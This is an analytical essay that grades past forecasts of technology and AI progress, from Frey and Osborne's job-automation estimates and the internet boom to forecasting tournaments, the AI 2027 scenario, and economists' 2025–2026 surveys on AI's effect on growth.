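In 2018 Osborne and Frey cited waiters as an example of the model's success. Their experts had labelled waiting tables as not automatable, the model had classed it as automatable, and a restaurant chain without waiters, Eatsa, had since opened. But Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019. The chain had shown that a restaurant could run without waiters, but it did not start a general move away from employing them.

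Other researchers got much lower figures from similar methods. A group at the University of Mannheim estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at risk, and the OECD put the share at 14 percent across its member countries. Both studies allowed for differences between people in the same occupation, which Osborne and Frey considered a minor factor. Employment figures can't show which estimate was best, because the estimates all concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.

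### The internet and productivity

Forecasters in the 1990s disagreed about the internet much as they now do about AI. In July 1997 Wired published *The Long Boom*, in which Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden predicted 25 years of prosperity. They thought the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which requires growth of about 5.9 percent a year. A year later the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine Red Herring that the internet's growth would slow drastically. He wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

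The quotation from Krugman is genuine. People often excuse it as part of a playful New York Times Magazine feature that looked back from a century in the future, and Krugman himself later recalled writing it for that feature, but it comes from a different article.

Syverson calculated in 2017 that US output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. By 2004, after nine years of faster growth, output per hour was about 11 percent higher than it would have been at the early-1990s growth rate of 1.6 percent.

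Krugman was clearly wrong about deployment. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and two-thirds in 2005, according to Pew Research Center surveys. He was probably wrong about the consequence too, but it is hard to say by how much. The productivity boom also came from cheaper computer chips and from software that had little to do with the internet, and nobody has a reliable figure for the internet's share.

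Schwartz and Leyden were right that a boom was under way but wrong about its size and length. The world economy has since grown by 3 to 4 percent a year, depending on how one converts currencies, so it takes around 20 years to double. In the United States the fast growth ended after about nine years, although people went on to use the internet far more. By 2015 output per hour was about 15 percent lower than it would have been if the boom had continued.

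Forecasters who extended the trend would have missed both the boom after 1995 and the slowdown after 2004. One would expect this pattern if information technology mostly gave businesses a large one-time improvement, spread over about a decade.

### Which way the errors went

| Forecast | Capability | Deployment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA on solar power | About right | Far too low | Total energy demand about right |
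| Zimmer on driverless cars | Too early | Far too high | Far too high |
| Hinton on radiologists | Partly right, but too broad | No separate forecast | Wrong direction, since demand for radiologists grew |
| Frey and Osborne on jobs | Too high for driving, too low for creative work | No firm date | No forecast, but the popular version was far too high |
| Schwartz and Leyden on the internet | About right | About right | Too high |
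| Krugman on the internet | No forecast | Too low | Probably too low |

Some forecasts overestimated what computers would be able to do, and others underestimated it. Frey and Osborne made both errors in one paper, because they judged difficulty partly by what seemed hard for computers in 2013.

Forecasts of deployment were too low for solar power and the internet and too high for driverless cars. A likely reason is that driverless cars needed more in place before new customers could benefit. A household can install solar panels whether or not its neighbours do, and early internet users could connect through their existing phone lines. A robotaxi company has to buy the cars, satisfy regulators and deal with rare dangers before it can carry its first passenger in a new city. In this respect, AI that treats patients or drives trucks is more like a robotaxi, and AI that writes text or code more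 like the internet.

Forecasts of consequences were mostly too high, especially about jobs. Hinton and the people who misquoted Frey and Osborne predicted job losses from what a machine could do, without asking whether employers would use it, what else the job involved or whether demand would grow. The exception was the forecast by Krugman, who doubted the technology.

These five cases illustrate a pattern, but they cannot show how often it occurs. They are well known partly because they went wrong, and a different five could have made forecasters look much better or much too cautious.

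## How forecasts about AI have fared since 2022

Since 2022 several groups have collected forecasts about AI with fixed deadlines before anyone knew the outcomes, so their samples don't depend on which forecasts became famous. Most of these forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. Most also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026, and they were right.

### The 2022 tournament

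The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four rounds of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

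By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38, but both did badly on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

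| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters also expected less change than experts did in climate technology, and there their caution made their forecasts more accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general expectation of slow change would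 explain both results, and it has worked well for superforecasters on the geopolitical questions where they built their reputation.

Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues similarly found that, over five years, predicting no new nuclear powers was as accurate as asking a specialist. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

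### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

The institute has since set up a larger project that collects new forecasts every month from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The questions about 2026 close at the end of December, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts.

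Benjamin Todd scores his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He is on the panel himself and is scoring his own side of the debate, since he argued in March 2025 that AI had a significant chance of matching people at nearly all mental work by 2030. He admits, though, that many of his own forecasts were too low. In the table, the expert forecast for programming problems comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the other figures come from Todd.

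| Measure | Other forecasts for the end of 2026 | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
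| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Task length here means how long a task takes a skilled person. Annualised revenue is roughly the latest month's sales times twelve. Todd's revenue forecast is for "frontier revenue", which may include other companies. It is the only forecast he thinks may prove too high.

Some of these results are better supported than others. Todd's figure of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 is close to Epoch AI's 40.7 percent. For the programming problems, the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33 percent rather than 53. Even 33 percent equals the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

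But that test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. A score of 33 percent means five correct answers, and the expert forecast of 14 percent means about two. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was clearly too low, but only by about three problems, which is much less surprising than an error of five years.

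Todd also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Tetlock and Karger say the median expert's forecast of 18 percent of US work hours in 2030 was about four times the level at the time, which puts that level at around 4.5 percent. Forecasters who expected 4 percent were in effect predicting that use would stop growing. Still, the error was less than two percentage points of work, far too little to show up in national statistics.

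Todd gives two reasons his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10 percent is to 20 percent, not 12. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will greatly underestimate progress on a benchmark where AI has only just begun to score. Forecasters can make the opposite mistake near the top of the scale, where a score has no room to double.

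### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of that year. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

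| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
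| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good: two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The jump on FrontierMath was easier to foresee than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24 percent at about the time of the survey. These forecasts also covered only a single year, so comparing them with the 2022 tournament is not quite fair. Yet Todd forecast FrontierMath more than half a year later, and his figure for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's for the end of 2025.

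The group was right about benchmarks but made large errors about two other consequences of AI. It underestimated revenue by about half, partly because the starting value was out of date. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and it grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple. The group also expected the share of Americans worried about technology to grow about fivefold, but it hardly changed.

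### Famous problems in mathematics

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about famous mathematical problems. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the December 2024 round, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the median was about 28 years too late.

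The researchers' median date of 2054 still left some chance of a solution by 2026. If AI has a 50 percent chance of solving such a problem within 30 years, and the chance is the same every year until it does, it has a 4.5 percent chance of doing so within two. The expert panel was less surprised. Tetlock and Karger give its median forecast as a 60 percent chance that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. On the same assumption, that implies about 8 percent by the end of 2026. Todd gave 7 percent by December 2027.

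The panel's experts also disagreed widely about this question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave AI a chance of 81 percent or more by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. It also warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, because people who believe in the field's potential are more likely to work in it. That may be true in general, but it can't explain forecasts that were too pessimistic.

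Researchers' forecasts have moved a lot from one survey to the next. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in October 2023 saw a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. The wording of the question also changes the answers substantially, as the 2026 review notes. The surveys are a useful record of what researchers thought, but a date that moves 13 years between two surveys can hardly be accurate to within a decade.

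Researchers haven't always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an earlier set of their forecasts about particular achievements, such as playing poker at the highest level. Six of the achievements came sooner than researchers expected and six came later, mostly by small margins. The recent run of underestimates may therefore reflect an unusual acceleration since 2024 more than a lasting bias, and forecasters who now compensate by predicting faster progress could expect too much.

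Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Todd notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but when many people make bold forecasts, some will be right by luck.

### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast of rapid AI progress. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon surpasses people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median estimate was somewhat later. They gave monthly figures for revenue, computing power and other measures, so they can compare their timetable with events.

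In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario had predicted. At 75 percent, AI would have taken the 16 months since publication to make the progress the scenario predicted for the first 12. An error of four months is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, and few other forecasters would have come as close.

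The measured pace of progress also depends on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first review, averaged over categories of prediction and put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging over single predictions gave 75 percent, but the project preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. For the August review, it dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of those had been badly wrong. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. Some of the apparent speed-up since the first review may therefore come from the change in method.

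A single pace of progress can also hide large differences between measures. A model of the scenario's central path had AI completing tasks of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, one-twentieth of that, seems on track. But the scenario's leading company was supposed to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic had about $65 billion. That is also more than the $55 billion the AI Futures Project gives as the scenario's figure for 2026.

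The scenario was least accurate about how people outside the AI companies would react. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would grow, since the survey measure it had chosen showed no increase. In the scenario, the Chinese government had also merged the country's AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. These errors matter for a ten-year forecast because governments and the public can speed up or slow down later developments.

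By November the team behind the scenario thought it had been too slow on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which puts the world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. During 2025, when progress looked slow, the team had pushed its forecasts later.

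METR's estimate is rough. Its researchers would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the low end the scenario might not be behind schedule. The estimate also covers only research inside one company, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the scenario, including its effects on the economy, is on schedule.

Another forecast of fast progress has a mixed record so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would match people at mental work by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as still undecided, and one as clearly wrong: that freely available models would fall far behind.

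### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies are the one group that mostly expected too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website from AI Forecast Ledger, lists three such misses for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. By August the site had graded five forecasts and counted one as correct. It deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair success rate for company leaders.

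Some of these verdicts also depend on how the forecast's wording is read. The AI Futures Project notes that general-purpose agents, which could order a meal or book a trip, struggled to find users in 2025. But by September that year, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. Altman was right if programmers' use of such tools counts as agents joining the workforce, but wrong if he meant the workforce in general.

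Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year matters little to someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2036. But if five-year and ten-year forecasts also took up to three times as long as stated, they could be late by as much as 10 and 20 years, and nobody can yet check whether they will be.

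Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is close to its deadline. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* was sceptical. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the forecast's standard in mathematics, but the forecast also names biology and engineering.

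### Forecasts of little economic effect

Forecasts that AI would not change the economy much by 2026 have been accurate, with jobs for young workers in exposed occupations as the main possible exception. People who expect modest change can count this as a success, but so can many who expect enormous change. Todd, for example, predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal "for a while". Suppose a sceptic gave a 99 percent chance that growth would look normal through 2026, and an enthusiast who expects growth to depart from its trend around 2030 gave 95 percent. Normal growth favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 99 to 95, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Normal growth is strong evidence only against forecasters who expected a large effect by now.

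### Why being right about capability isn't enough

Knowing how well AI will score on a benchmark isn't enough to predict what people will do with AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who thinks AI will take decades to replace human workers, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much the scores mean. Both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy.

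In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relation between participants' accuracy in the first years of its tournament and their views on long-term risks. So a forecaster's short-term accuracy gives little reason to prefer their view of the 2030s.

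Forecasters also have more data for predicting AI's capabilities than for predicting its effects on work. Many benchmarks have a record of past scores, and their tasks have clear answers. The effects on work depend on employers, customers and regulators as well as on the technology, so the same people can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about its consequences.

Revenue comes closer to measuring AI's consequences, because it reflects what customers will pay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks AI models have become more impressive as fast as the optimists expected, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expected. Revenue growth is evidence against his claim about usefulness, since it beat even the optimists' forecasts. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Superforecasters could therefore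 greatly underestimate revenue and still be right about GDP.

That combination can't last if revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate. If revenue tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion by mid-2029, about 8 percent of today's US GDP. Long before then, either revenue growth will slow sharply or AI will become a large part of the economy.

Counting each correct or mistaken forecast separately can also exaggerate the evidence. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than most people expected, and this one development could explain all four results. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is closer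 to 3 to 1.

The sceptics' correct forecasts overlap in the same way. GDP, productivity and total employment all depend on how widely firms use AI, so a forecaster who was right that all three would look normal in 2026 should get credit for closer to one correct forecast than three.

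## What forecasters expect now, and why they disagree

Forecasters can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about its effect on the economy, so a useful survey has to ask about the two separately. Karger and colleagues did so between October 2025 and February 2026, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey and forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050.

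In their summary, Karger and colleagues call the economists "leading", which slightly overstates their standing. Only two of the 69 came from their list of well-known economists, and 37 percent had published in one of the top five journals. About 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey. Adjusting for experience and region changes the results little, but economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may still think differently about it from those who aren't.

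### Three levels of AI progress

The survey describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The levels depend only on what AI can do. A robot must do housework as cheaply and reliably as a person to count, but it counts even if regulations keep it out of people's homes. The growth figures in the table are the economists' median forecasts of average yearly US GDP growth.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
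|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than any freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of work take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
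| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The groups hardly differ in how much progress they expect. Economists put the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 61 percent, AI experts at 62 percent and superforecasters at 55 percent. Economists differ far more from one another. A quarter of them give the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter give it at least 60 percent.

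### What they expect for growth

Respondents also gave an unconditional forecast, which weights every possibility by its probability. The next table compares it with their forecast for the rapid scenario.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
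| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expect GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, close to the 2.4 percent average from 2021 to 2025. Most official and private forecasters expect growth to slow to around 2 percent in the late 2020s, and the two forecasts that reach the late 2040s put it at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists are therefore about a percentage point more optimistic about the 2040s, presumably largely because of AI.

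Even for the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most tasks, the typical economist makes a status quo forecast for GDP, one within the range of past decades. The forecast growth would make the economy about 39 percent larger after ten years, compared with 28 percent at 2.5 percent a year. The last ten-year period when US growth averaged above 3.5 percent was 1992 to 2001.

Ordinary life would change more than GDP in that scenario. Economists expect labour-force participation to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute around 10 million of the lost workers to AI. The economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast, but the median household would be only 7 percent richer. Unemployment would rise only slightly, to 6 percent, partly because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

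The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are or how much they disagree. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist gives an 80 percent chance that growth will be between 1 and 7 percent. The top quarter of AI experts have central forecasts of at least 10 percent, compared with at least 4.5 percent for the top quarter of economists.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

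An overall forecast should equal the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by their probabilities. If we treat the economists' medians as means, growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario implies about 2.4 percent in the other two:

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86 = 2.4

Economists' forecasts of 2.0 percent for slow progress and 2.6 percent for moderate progress average 2.3 percent, which is consistent with their overall forecast. This is only a rough check, because medians don't have to average this way, but it shows no sign that economists forget about rapid progress when they give their overall forecast.

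The AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s are less consistent with each other. Their medians are 2.6 percent for slow progress, 4.0 percent for moderate and 5.3 percent for rapid. They give the two faster scenarios a combined probability of 62 percent. Even if all of that went to the moderate scenario, the weighted average would be about 3.5 percent, but their overall forecast is 3.0 percent. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. That could explain why the overall forecast is lower than their scenario forecasts imply.

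### Why economists expect so little from rapid progress

In their written explanations, economists most often argued that technology spreads slowly and unevenly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that very capable AI could reduce GDP by causing unrest, war or a mass exit from work. But respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these problems.

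Ageing and trade wars may well slow growth whether AI improves quickly or slowly, so they can't explain why economists expect annual growth to be only 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Economists must expect slow adoption, bottlenecks or harm done by AI to limit the gain.

By 2050 the extra growth would make the economy about 41 percent larger than in the slow scenario. Counting only the hours of work saved, AI would produce that gain by taking over 29 percent of all work at no cost. Economists are therefore predicting, in effect, that 20 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks, it will have replaced well under half of human work. If AI spread only as fast as electric motors did, it would be doing 30 percent of the economy's work by the early 2040s, even without the rapid scenario. The economists' forecast for rapid progress therefore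 looks low even by that standard.

A forecast of modest change is easier to defend if much of the new output has little value. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a blog post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, points out that nearly all economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. An economy can have the capacity to grow faster and still lack products people are eager to buy.

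### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, collected 14 published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought that forecasters who have the same AI in mind mostly agree about adoption and about how far AI can replace human work.

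The collection partly supports him. Only two of the 14 estimates exceed 3 percentage points a year, and both come from models in which AI eventually automates all work. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year, while wages fall by around 85 percent. The low estimates mostly assume AI much like that of 2023, used for a small share of tasks.

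The low estimates are also less independent than they look. An International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe reuses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, profitability and labour savings, a European Central Bank study uses his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his figure for profitability. The Bank for International Settlements assumes an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth, based partly on a Goldman Sachs estimate. Counting 12 institutions on one side and two on the other therefore counts some of the same evidence several times.

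Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, because people who imagine the same level of AI progress still disagree about growth. To measure this, they fit a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, combine the distributions, and divide the total variance (how widely the possible growth rates are spread) into four parts. The figures below are for economists.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
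|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own stated uncertainty. Of the spread that comes from disagreement between forecasters, about 98 percent concerns how AI would affect growth, and only 2 percent concerns how fast AI will progress.

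The 2 percent is so small partly because economists expect similar growth in each scenario. The most optimistic quarter of economists give rapid progress a chance of 20 percent or more, and the least optimistic quarter give it less than 7 percent. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. If everyone expected growth of 20 percent in the rapid scenario, the same gap would change it by more than two points. Karger and colleagues imagine two forecasters who expect growth of 6 and 8 percent in the rapid scenario but give it chances of 10 and 40 percent. Their overall forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is, rather than about its effects.

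The method also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, since the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points of growth in 2030. A more serious problem is that Karger and colleagues cap extreme values in the combined distributions at 10 percent growth. The cap sensibly keeps a few outliers from dominating the result, but it also reduces the forecasts of explosive growth that the public argument is about.

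A second survey supports their conclusion more directly. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same scenarios to its expert panel, which includes computer scientists. In the rapid scenario, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5.0 percent by 2030, and the median economist expected 3.0 percent. A quarter of the computer scientists expected more than 9 percent. Both groups were given the same description of AI, and the computer scientists thought rapid progress was slightly less likely than the economists did.

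Economists on that panel gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but both groups' overall growth forecast was 2.5 percent. The two samples contain different people, so the higher figure doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Still, the comparison shows that economists can think rapid AI progress is twice as likely and forecast the same growth.

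Karger and colleagues are therefore right about the people they surveyed, and Cunningham is at least partly right about published forecasts, which assume very different kinds of AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey offers a more specific explanation, that the divergence comes largely from economists' belief in weak links. That is a disagreement about AI's effects, but it depends on whether AI will leave any weak links for people to fill.

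### Cunningham's reply

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) finds the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario hard to understand. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task a person can, including physical work through robots, and considers the rapid scenario close to that. He argues that if people expected such AI to be either wonderful or disastrous for GDP, their ranges should be much wider. Instead, even the pessimistic end of the range is higher in the rapid scenario, where the median economist's 10th percentile for the late 2040s is 1.0 percent, compared with 0.4 percent overall.

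His own calculation starts with 100 million AI workers in the United States, roughly one for each high-end AI chip he expects to exist worldwide in 2030, and doubles their number every year. In the standard model he uses, labour earns two-thirds of income, so doubling the whole workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59, even with no new machines. (His draft gives a rise of only a third, apparently by mistake.) The gain in the first year would be smaller, because about 170 million people already work, so doubling the AI workers would increase the total workforce from 270 to 370 million. That would raise output by nearly a quarter, still far more than anything in the survey.

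Cunningham also tests the argument about slow adoption. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, and firms close only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has more than doubled despite the slow adjustment.

That result depends on measuring the gap in dollars. If firms instead close 3.5 percent of the proportional gap each year, output is only about a third higher after five years, but by then it is growing by almost 12 percent a year. Slow adoption can delay such a boom for several years, but it can't keep growth at 3.5 percent into the 2040s if potential output doubles every year.

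The weak point in Cunningham's calculation is the doubling, which requires one chip to do the work of one person in any job, and the supply of chips and robots to keep doubling. The survey's rapid scenario is more modest, since AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all of them, and the scenario doesn't specify how many robots exist. When economists mention bottlenecks, Cunningham replies that if any task still needs a person, AGI hasn't arrived. This is correct by his definition, but it means that his calculation and the economists' forecasts describe somewhat different scenarios.

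### Problems with the scenarios

Critics have also objected to the scenarios, which the Forecasting Research Institute first used with its expert panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, objects that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress. It includes AI that can resolve most customer complaints and robots that can make coffee and load some dishwashers, and none of the scenarios has AI stagnating. The post argues that respondents may treat the slow scenario as a minimum and adjust upwards. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

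One of the researchers behind the panel replied that respondents choose the best match, so anyone who expects stagnation can choose "slow". Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply answers the complaint about the missing option, but only a test with different wording could settle the one about anchoring.

Each scenario also combines mental and physical work. Karger and colleagues report that respondents whose expectations differed from the descriptions mostly expected faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Someone who expected very fast progress in research and much slower progress in kitchen work still had to choose one scenario, so two people with the same expectations may have chosen different ones.

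The institute also reported the percentages as probabilities at first, although it had asked its panel what share of members would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose everyone is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "rapid". The average answer is 30 percent, but there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The forum post compares this with an election forecast, in which a predicted vote share of 55 percent is not a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

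Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match, and they describe the answers as probabilities. A forecast of the panel's judgment is close to a probability of the scenario itself if the experts of 2030 nearly all agree, but uneven progress makes a split more likely. The 14 percent for rapid progress is therefore less reliable than it appears. The growth forecasts are more reliable because respondents gave them directly.

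### How far apart the timelines are

Outside this survey, people's forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

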